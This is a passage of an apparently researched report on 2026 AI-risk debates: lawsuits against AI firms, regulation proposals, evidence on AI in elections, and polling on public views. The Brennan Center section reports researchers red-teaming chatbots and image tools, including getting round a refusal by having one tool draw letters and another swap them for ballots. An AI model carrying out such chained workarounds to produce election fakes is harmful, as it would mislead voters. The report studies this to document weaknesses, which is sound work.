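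If Pirate Wires is right, Coxon misled people about having help, and that would count against him. Needing help would not be surprising, since few 27-year-olds know what to do when 100 million people read their posts. But a booked interview is not evidence of whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling its models. Hubinger, who still worked there, had said publicly that it had no such plan.

### Warnings as evidence in court

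On 18 September, six days after Amodei's call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

The subscribers' claim treats AI safety as a cartel. If competing companies agree to stop improving their products, none of them has to fear losing customers to a better one, and customers pay the same for less. American antitrust law forbids such agreements even when the companies have noble reasons. But companies that each decide independently to slow down after reading the same report have not broken the law just by acting alike. The subscribers therefore need evidence of an agreement, and public statements two days apart are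 weak evidence of one.

The leaders' legal protection also depends on what they supported. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The July letter was a request of this kind. A call for companies to slow down by themselves has less protection, and the state lawmakers who asked for that on 4 September had no power to suspend federal antitrust law. Amodei seems to have seen the danger, because he asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance from regulators.

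The second lawsuit came from the opposite side of the debate. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

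If a company's leader has warned of a danger, the company will find it hard to plead ignorance, but a judge can't tell from the warning how large the danger is. To weigh the harm, a court would need an estimate of its likelihood, and such estimates have weaknesses.

Four of the companies now face both suits. Slowing down together would strengthen the subscribers' case against them, while carrying on would strengthen the nonprofits' case. A law ordering all of them to slow down would ease both problems, so the companies have a legal reason to want regulation, in addition to any commercial or moral one.

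The suits also discourage executives from being honest. A company lawyer who reads both complaints might well advise them to stop talking about catastrophe. Silence may not help much, since Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement and the nonprofits sued Meta anyway. But if executives did go quiet, the public would lose a source of information about what the people building AI believe.

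### Too much regulation, and too little

Critics on both sides objected to Anthropic's own proposals. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under the draft, evaluators could test AI models without a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an *imminent* catastrophic risk.

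That is a demanding standard. Suppose government scientists thought a model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within the next ten years. Many people would want to stop it, but the risk isn't imminent, so the government would probably lose in court. The people most worried about AI fear dangers like this one, so it isn't surprising that the draft disappointed them.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Leading the Future wants that too, so on this point the draft put Anthropic on the same side as the group it was paying to oppose. Anthropic replied that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

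In November Amodei published a tougher plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

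Sacks had been saying this about Anthropic for more than a year, so the details of the plan can't be what first convinced him. He could still be right about the plan, depending on who would pay for each rule. Risk assessments and outside tests cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so they are a heavier burden on the small one. But if the law applied only to companies training the most powerful models, most start-ups would never have to pay, and the smaller companies affected would be rivals with billions of dollars.

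The waiting period is harder to see as a favour to Anthropic. The company with the strongest model would have to stop first, while its competitors caught up. They would have to wait in turn when they reached the same point, so their ranking might end up much the same, but a company that was racing ahead would have little reason to volunteer for such a rule. Anthropic would have found it easier to accept unlicensed evaluators and a high bar in court, which were both in the October draft that safety advocates attacked as too weak.

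## Did AI do the damage to elections that was predicted?

We can compare warnings about AI's effect on elections with what happened because, unlike most warnings about AI harm, they come with a date. Nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote in 2023 or 2024, soon after ChatGPT made generative AI famous. Many people predicted how this technology, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, would affect those elections.

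### The warnings before 2024

Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Calvet-Bademunt of the Future of Free Speech, a think tank. Deepfakes are AI-made recordings or images of real people saying or doing things they never did. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections (Simon and Altay, 2025), quotes a prediction of "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a remark that anybody who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention. Leading figures in politics, business and the media told the World Economic Forum in two successive years that AI and false information could do severe damage within two years.

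Governments and companies acted on the warnings. PolitiFact counts sixteen US states that passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns. Many of these laws required labels on AI-made media close to an election. In February 2024, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies signed an accord against deceptive AI in that year's elections. The New Republic remarked on the companies' eagerness, given how they usually treat regulation, and asked whether the attention to AI might be a bigger threat than AI itself.

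Surveys found widespread concern too. In the 2023 Expert Survey, 86% of AI researchers thought that AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% thought the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. In a survey of eight countries, including Brazil, Japan, Britain and the United States, 84% of people were concerned about others using AI to create fake content. But neither survey produced an election forecast. Someone can be very worried about fake medical advice or fake nude photos and still expect the next election to go normally. According to Calvet-Bademunt, 40% of European voters in another survey were afraid of AI being misused during elections.

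### What researchers found

People who went looking for AI fakes in the elections of 2023 and 2024 found few. Simon and Altay collected these counts:

| Where | What was in the sample | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Claims that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
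| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified | Under 1% |
| Several countries | 1,695 checks by the organisation Logically Facts | 1.35% |

The last row amounts to about 23 items. The Alan Turing Institute, which specialises in AI, found 16 viral cases of AI fakes or AI-enabled disinformation during Britain's 2024 general election, and 11 in that year's French and EU elections combined. It found no evidence that these cases meaningfully changed any result, though some stirred up hatred against politicians.

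Much of the AI content wasn't meant to fool anyone. Indian parties used AI to translate speeches in a country with more than 22 languages. NPR (2024) reported that Indonesia's Golkar party used AI to make a video of Suharto, a dictator who had died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, soon won the presidency, but probably few voters thought Suharto was alive. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed a worldwide collection of AI uses in elections and found that half weren't deceptive. People could have made the deceptive half cheaply without AI.

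These counts depend on what fact-checkers choose to check, and the right-hand column would leave out any fake so good that nobody recognised it. A low share also does not prove a low impact, since one fake at the right moment could matter more than a thousand that nobody watched.

The most famous possible example of AI damaging an election is a fake audio clip that went viral in Slovakia two days before the 2023 parliamentary election. In it, the leading pro-European candidate seemed to be planning electoral fraud. His pro-Russian opponent won, and some people called this the first election that a deepfake had swung. Simon and Altay side with two researchers who think that Slovaks' distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia explain both the result and why so many people shared the clip. That plausibly explains the opponent's popularity, but it can't show that the clip changed no votes,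 because nobody can rerun the election without it.

The most careful reassurances are therefore modest. Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024) reports that Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, knew of no election that deepfakes had decided. Simon and Altay go a bit further, arguing that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces, such as a gap between the polls and the results. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

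This is right about very large effects. But polls often miss by two or three points even without AI, so a one-point shift caused by AI couldn't be told apart from ordinary polling error. Some elections are won by less than a point. It is fair to say that 2024 showed no sign of a large effect, but not that AI had no effect.

### Why the fakes changed so little

Simon and Altay explain the small effects mostly with older research on campaigning, much of it unrelated to AI, which shows that persuading large numbers of people is very hard. In 2017 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 40 field experiments on American campaigns. On average, contacting voters and showing them ads had no effect on whom they chose in general elections. In nine new experiments of their own, the average effect was also zero.

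Later researchers ran much bigger tests. In one, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the ads had a real but tiny effect on turnout. In another, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, which made no detectable difference to turnout or to what people thought of the candidates. If hundreds of professional ads have so little effect, there's no obvious reason why a fake should have more.

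A fake also has to reach voters. AI can write a million messages for almost nothing, but people have no more time to read them, and campaigns still have to pay to put them in front of voters. People who want false stories about a politician can already find plenty. Often these are real photographs with the wrong caption, which researchers call "cheap fakes", and they work well enough that more sophisticated fakes aren't needed.

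Partisanship may also limit how many votes a fake can change. Most voters form an attachment to a party early in life and judge new information by it. Someone who already hates a candidate may send a fake about that candidate to friends who feel the same way, but none of them would have voted for the candidate anyway.

Before 2024 some people thought AI would get around these obstacles through microtargeting, tailoring messages to each voter using personal data. When Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4, the tailored ones were no more persuasive than the generic ones. American campaign staff in 2024 mostly used AI to draft emails and social media posts and to organise events, partly because few of them knew how to do anything more ambitious with it.

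One gap in Simon and Altay's argument is that the average effect of zero comes from general elections, where most voters can rely on party labels. Their reasoning is weaker for primaries, referendums and non-partisan local races, where voters have no such labels to guide them.

They also argue that AI can make a fake look better but can hardly make people trust its source. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had found a way around this problem. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, and had placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Readers who trusted those outlets had no reason to doubt the bylines. The number of stories placed does not show how many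 people read them or changed their minds because of them.

### Why the alarm ran ahead of the evidence

Many well-informed people shared fears about AI and elections that may have been exaggerated. One possible explanation is what the psychologist Amy Orben calls a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", which Simon and Altay draw on. A new technology spreads, people worry about it, and politicians ask researchers for answers. The researchers start more or less from scratch, and before they have finished, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead. Earlier examples include fears that radio would allow mass manipulation and that Photoshop would stop people believing photographs.

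Another cause is the third-person effect, the tendency to think that other people are easier to fool than oneself. If everyone in a group believes that they would spot a deepfake but most of the others wouldn't, either most of them are wrong about themselves or all of them are wrong about the others. A combined analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries suggests that people are wrong about others, at least for written news. On average, participants were good at telling false stories from true ones, and they erred more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones.

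Simon and Altay also attribute some of the alarm to self-interest. Frightening claims about a product can attract investors, bold predictions get more attention than cautious ones, and a politician may prefer talking about deepfakes to talking about inequality. But they don't think the alarm was mainly cynical. Many of the people who raised it had watched governments and mobs use earlier technologies against them, and others reasonably thought that a technology is easiest to regulate when it's new.

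This explains why people might exaggerate a danger, but it isn't evidence that they did. Sceptics have their own reasons to be biased. Simon publicly doubted the predictions in 2023, which makes him a better forecaster than most but also gives him a reason to see the results as vindication.

The review acknowledges that the warnings may have worked. If state laws, company rules and cautious campaign lawyers kept fakes out of the 2024 elections, the low counts partly reflect those precautions. In that case, Jourová's "atomic bomb" warning may have helped prevent the damage she feared.

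### Chatbots that do change minds

The best evidence against the reassuring view appeared in December 2025, five months after Simon and Altay's review. Two groups of researchers tested conversations with chatbots instead of images or ads, and both found that chatbots can change people's political opinions.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate in conversations with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. They did the same with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before national elections in 2025. Participants rated their preference on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect that researchers had measured for video ads in the two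 previous presidential elections. A chatbot that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters less. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points.

The larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, *Science*), tested what makes AI models persuasive on political issues. In it, 19 models discussed 707 issues with 76,977 adults in Britain. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue raised the effect by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the person added very little. With every setting chosen to maximise persuasion, the average participant moved about 16 points towards the chatbot's position, and those who had disagreed at the start moved about 26.

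The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Simon and Altay had raised the hope that AI persuades best when the evidence is on its side. The *Science* results suggest that a long list of factual claims can be persuasive even when some are false. The study's findings on personalisation, though, are consistent with Simon and Altay's view.

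These effects are large enough to show that AI can persuade people about politics. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models are far more capable in general and are unlikely to be worse at persuasion.

### From an experiment to an election result

Moving someone four points on a scale doesn't necessarily change their vote. A Trump supporter whose support for Harris rises from 5 to 9 out of 100 still votes for Trump. The effect also fades, though in the British study about two-fifths of it remained after a month, which is quite a lot for one conversation.

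The participants had also agreed to talk, and the researchers paid them. Outside a study, a campaign has to find people willing to discuss politics with its chatbot, and those who agree may well support it already. Simon and Altay cite Chen and colleagues, who found that AI can match human persuaders when people have to listen, but that traditional campaign methods are currently much easier to scale.

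A rough formula shows how much depends on reach:

change in the margin = 2 × share of voters reached × share of those who switch × (share of conversations that favour one side − share that favour the other)

The calculation multiplies by 2 because each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center poll which found that 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If all of those people had talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, every conversation had favoured the same candidate, and 4% of them had switched, the margin would have moved by 0.64 percentage points. If 60% of the conversations had favoured one candidate and 40% the other, it would have moved by about 0.13 points.

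Real conversations were much less partisan than that. The political scientist Jonathan Nagler looked at people's conversations with two chatbots and found that 5% to 18% of queries were political. Users asked for facts, such as the date of the election, far more often than for judgements, such as whom to vote for.

But if half of all voters talked politics with one company's chatbot, and the company quietly set it to favour a candidate, the same formula would give four points, enough to decide many elections. Simon and Altay accept that a company could try this, but expect all but the subtlest attempts to be discovered and cause a backlash. They may be right, but a bias too subtle to be noticed could still make a difference of one point.

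### The 2026 midterms

The US midterms of November 2026 were a good test of whether precautions had kept the 2024 elections quiet, because campaigns largely stopped being careful. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics that tracks political advertising, estimated that campaigns spent only $50,000 on AI ads in the 2024 elections. By early October 2026, it had tracked $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI ads, according to Ridout and Franz (2026), *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Ten days later, the count had reached 220 ads and at least $137 million, according to Greenwood (2026), *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

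After the election, the total spent on promoting AI-generated ads was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) takes these figures from the journalism institute Poynter. The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was only $50,000, which is very little in American politics. The $187 million went on showing people the ads, and making them with AI is cheap. It is separate from the roughly $70 million that groups spent to support or oppose candidates over AI rules. Wesleyan's count includes any ad made at least partly with AI, not only deepfakes.

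Still, some of the ads were the kind people had feared. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) gave examples including defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) noted that no federal law regulated the use of AI in politics. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI.

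Republican ads in Texas used AI to show James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, as a Bible-defacing radical, and many Democrats decided that the ads would help their side. Talarico replied with an ad in which he walked past television sets that were playing them, and said he didn't need AI because the truth about his opponent, Ken Paxton, was "bad enough". Shuham (2026) reported in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* that another of his ads carried the label "Made by humans, not AI". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Paxton might have done better to simply quote Talarico, since left and right both distrust AI. In the same article, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor warned that an ad can leave an emotional impression even on people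 who know it's fake.

NPR reported after the election that the AI ads hadn't swayed voters. So soon after a vote, that verdict has to rest mainly on results, polls and the judgement of people who followed the campaigns, and the results are weak evidence of the ads' effect. The party behind 90% of the ads did very badly, but without them it might have lost five more House seats, or five fewer. Comparing races with and without AI ads wouldn't settle the question either, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close result.

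Measuring the effect properly would take an experiment in which a campaign showed the AI ad in some randomly chosen areas and an ordinary ad in others, then compared the votes. Without such an experiment, the best reason to believe NPR's conclusion is the older research. If political ads in general elections have an average effect of about zero, ads made with AI probably do too, unless they affect voters differently, and nothing in the 2026 results suggests that they do.

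The mayoral race in Los Angeles earlier that year is weaker evidence still, though commentators made much of it. AI videos for the candidate Spencer Pratt spread widely, but he didn't get the result he wanted. Washington Monthly (2026) argues that voters are suspicious of AI ads, but admits that one campaign isn't enough to judge by. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such videos are meant for online influencers who already like the candidate, and can bring in donations and followers from across the country. Most of those people can't vote in Los Angeles. If that's correct, campaigns may keep making AI ads even if the ads never change a vote.

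The midterms weaken the idea that AI did little damage in 2024 only because of precautions. Campaigns spent thousands of times as much on AI content as in 2024, most of it unlabelled, and there was still no sign of a large swing. But this content was mostly ads from known political groups, and opponents had weeks to answer them. The Slovak clip was anonymous and appeared two days before the vote, so the midterms are weak evidence of how well a fake like that would work now.

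### What chatbots told voters, and what they would fake

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested what AI would do for someone who wanted to mislead voters. Between February and August 2026, its researchers posed as election deniers, modelled on real deniers' social media posts, and put false claims to six chatbots, including Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. All six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, but they made small mistakes. For example, Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker couldn't rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

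Every image tool that the researchers tested, however, made convincing fakes, including pictures of a person stuffing a drop box with ballots and of a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were real, most chatbots answered incorrectly, sometimes about images they had made themselves.

Some of the refusals were weak, according to Ahmed, who worked on the study. When asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, the image generator Runway drew the scene with ordinary letters instead. The researchers then gave that picture to Gemini and asked it to replace the letters with ballots, and it did. When they repeated the tests in October, Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved and answered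 such requests with cartoons.

The tests show what a liar could get from these tools a month before the vote, but not how many liars used them or whether any voter saw the results. Simon and Altay would add that a liar could already make most of these images with Photoshop. The finding that chatbots can't recognise fakes is in some ways more troubling, because a careful voter might well ask one whether something is fake.

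Chatbots can also give voters wrong information by accident. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, checked chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Most chatbots were accurate 92% to 95% of the time, and answers in Spanish were worse, Bode and Groome report. If each of the 8% of adults who used a chatbot for election information had asked one such question, about one adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer. Many of those errors would be harmless, but a wrong deadline could stop someone from voting.

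### Damage that vote counts don't show

Election studies measure whether something changed how people voted, so they would miss some of the worst things AI could do to democracy. If a woman decides not to run for office because someone has spread fake nude images of her, her absence won't show up in a study of votes. Simon and Altay think this kind of harassment gets too little attention because people are so worried about deepfakes of presidents. One person in NPR's 2024 report described a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people had started to give up. People who give up on knowing what's true may still vote for their usual party, so election studies could miss this harm too.

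The *liar's dividend*, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as an AI fake, could also do harm without changing an election result. So could damage to research tools such as surveys. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI posing as a survey respondent could pass nearly all the checks that online surveys use to catch bots. Unreliable polls would weaken the argument that a large AI effect would have shown up as a gap between polls and results.

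The effects of concentrated power are even harder to measure with election studies. If more people get their news from a few chatbots, the companies that run them gain influence over what everyone reads, and news organisations may lose the income that pays for reporting. That would affect all candidates and regions at once, over many years. Election studies compare people who were exposed to something with people who weren't, and in this case everyone would be exposed.

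The same goes for surveillance. A government that uses AI to read the opposition's messages and identify everyone at its rallies could frighten people out of politics long before polling day. Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic countries, and accept that AI could strengthen the methods that make elections elsewhere a formality. Fact-checkers in such a country might find no deepfakes, because its government wouldn't need them. Researchers would have to look for the damage in arrests, who dares to stand for office and which newspapers have closed.

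## How does the public respond to warnings and conflicting claims?

Warnings about AI can also do harm. If people often hear that any video could be fake, they may stop believing real ones, and if they hear a lot about extinction, they may care less about harms that are already happening. Researchers have tested both concerns in experiments. They know much less about how people respond when they hear both that AI could kill everyone and that this claim is nonsense.

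### Experts, the public and the polls of 2026

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. It found the experts through AI conference programmes. It published the results in April 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
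| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |

People who expect AI to be bad for society are less likely to make a career of it, so the experts' optimism doesn't prove that the public is misinformed. Their optimism is also consistent with the Expert Survey's 5% median, since most of the researchers surveyed were optimists too. The experts and the public nearly agreed on regulation, and more than half of each group worried that the government would do too little.

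*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports the results of Pew's yearly surveys since 2021. The share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. That was the year after ChatGPT appeared and also the year of the extinction statement, so we can't tell from the jump whether people were reacting to the technology or to the warnings. Young adults have become more worried since then, but the overall share has stayed between 50% and 52%, despite three more years of warnings and far more capable AI.

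Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of randomly chosen participants. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the wording affected the percentages. Pew offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% of people chose in 2026. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 55% said harm and 34% said good.

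In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser restates this as 73% believing there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a slightly different claim, because the poll measured worry and doesn't show what probability people had in mind.

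In the same poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents doing so by themselves. The researchers in the University College London survey had similar priorities.

Most Americans also want AI companies to slow down. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts the share who say AI is developing too fast at 64%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people want to slow development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping companies from developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety.

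Worry about jobs has grown too. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports similar pessimism from a survey of 37 countries. These surveys measure expectations, and the layoff figures for 2026 suggest that AI mostly hasn't caused the expected job losses yet.

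### How many people don't know?

The share of people who say they don't know depends heavily on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 adults in early 2026 and surveyed most of them again in the summer. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 8% were unsure in the summer whether AI would be good or bad for the country over the next ten years. In the earlier survey, 26% were unsure about AI's effect on household energy and water bills, and 30% about its effect on competition with China.

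People were surer that the government should do more to regulate AI than about which level of government should lead. In the summer, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and just 1% weren't sure. But when the center asked in the spring whether federal or state government should take the lead, a third couldn't say, though Leading the Future and its opponents spent much of the year fighting over whether to have one federal law or many state ones.

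People who hadn't used AI in the past month were also less sure about its effect on the country, with 15% answering "not sure", compared with 5% of frequent users. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that large shares of adults were unsure what AI would do in healthcare, though 60% were uncomfortable with it making diagnoses or deciding on treatments.

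Uncertainty seems to be falling as worry rises. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* (2026) shows that "not sure" answers have become less common in most age groups, while concern about risks such as lost privacy has grown in all of them. Polls like these usually question different people each time, so the people who were undecided may not be the ones who became worried. Some of them may have become optimists while some former optimists became worried.

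### Party, and the warnings of September

In June, Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of seven points. In July, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) still described the issue as not polarised, although it noted some differences between the parties. In September, Coxon resigned, Amodei called for a slowdown and President Trump called the danger a hoax in a series of posts. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that, in a poll that began four days after Trump's posts, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said AI's risks were very serious.

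The difference between the seven-point and 24-point gaps may not be due to Trump, because the two pollsters asked different questions. Calling a risk "very serious" is a stronger statement than saying you are more concerned than excited. YouGov also uses a panel of volunteers, whereas Pew invites people at random.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question in 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals who were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. So the gap opened because liberals became more worried. Conservatives might also have grown more worried if their leaders had talked about AI differently, but the poll can't show that.

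The best comparison for judging whether the September warnings changed anyone's mind is Quinnipiac's question about daily life. The share expecting more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in late September, a difference well within what chance can produce, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times. But the warnings were about catastrophe, and this question wasn't. Someone could have read Coxon's posts, come to fear human extinction and still expected AI to be useful in daily life. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports rising concern in Britain after the warnings, and the title of YouGov's American poll also describes concern as "rising quickly". The warnings may therefore have increased fear of extinction, but separating their effect from everything else that happened in 2026 would take polls from just before and just after them.

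People can change their minds about AI within a few months. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, and the increase was just as large among the 1,241 people who took part both times. Over the same period, their expectations of AI's effect on the country did not change by more than chance would explain. Perhaps people form opinions more readily about a building that a company may put up nearby than about the impact of AI.

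### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk reduces concern about AI's present harms. *Nature*'s editors relied on it in 2023 when they asked people to stop talking about doomsday, and Kayser-Bril's account of how companies weakened European rules also depends on it. People made the claim often, but there was very little evidence for it before two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested it.

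Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned each participant to read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items as headlines with short opening texts in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

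Participants then rated both existential and immediate risks. In the first experiment, they rated what AI was capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment used all three ratings. Likelihood and severity are two of the four things a harm claim can be about, and few polls measure them separately.

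The extinction headlines did what their critics would expect to beliefs about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows what the same headlines did to ratings of present harms, compared with reading no headlines:

| Rating of AI's present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
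|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Five of the six numbers are positive, but they should be negative if the distraction hypothesis were right. The exception is how large an impact people expected from present harms, which fell by 0.42.

That fall looks reliable on its own, since chance would produce one so large less than once in 100 tries. But Hoes and Gilardi had listed 69 hypotheses in advance, and anyone who tests 69 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold should expect three or four to look true. After a correction for this, the chance of such a result was 5.1%, just above the threshold. The rise of 0.18 was the only change in the table that passed the corrected test.

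The third experiment was partly a test of whether the fall would recur, and it didn't. From the published figures, the true effect in that experiment was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. This rules out a fall as large as the previous one, at least for the people who took part, but a small one remains possible. Nationality might also explain the different results. Half of the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so an effect found only in Britain would not have appeared in the third.

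On the whole, the experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation. The paper's title slightly overstates the results by claiming that such stories "do not distract". Hoes and Gilardi describe the results more carefully as no consistent evidence of distraction.

Participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if "existential" means everyone could die. Perhaps people give a similar score, such as 8 out of 10, to anything they consider very bad.

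Many who make the distraction argument, however, are concerned with how institutions divide limited attention and money, which a headline experiment can't measure. Participants can rate both dangers highly, but a newspaper editor has only one front page, a foundation has a fixed budget, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. Extinction could crowd out discrimination in all three places even if readers remained just as worried about discrimination as before. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following three years of news coverage.

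Governments' actions give some support to both sides. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed five months after the extinction statement, dealt at length with bias, fraud, privacy and workers' jobs. The British government's AI Safety Summit took place the same week and concentrated on the most serious dangers, partly on the grounds that other international bodies were already dealing with the rest. We can't tell from either case what the politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. To find out, someone would have to compare newspapers, funders or legislatures that had heard a lot of such warnings with otherwise similar ones that hadn't.

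### Which warnings move people?

Some campaigners have concluded that warning about extinction is a poor way to get people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling.

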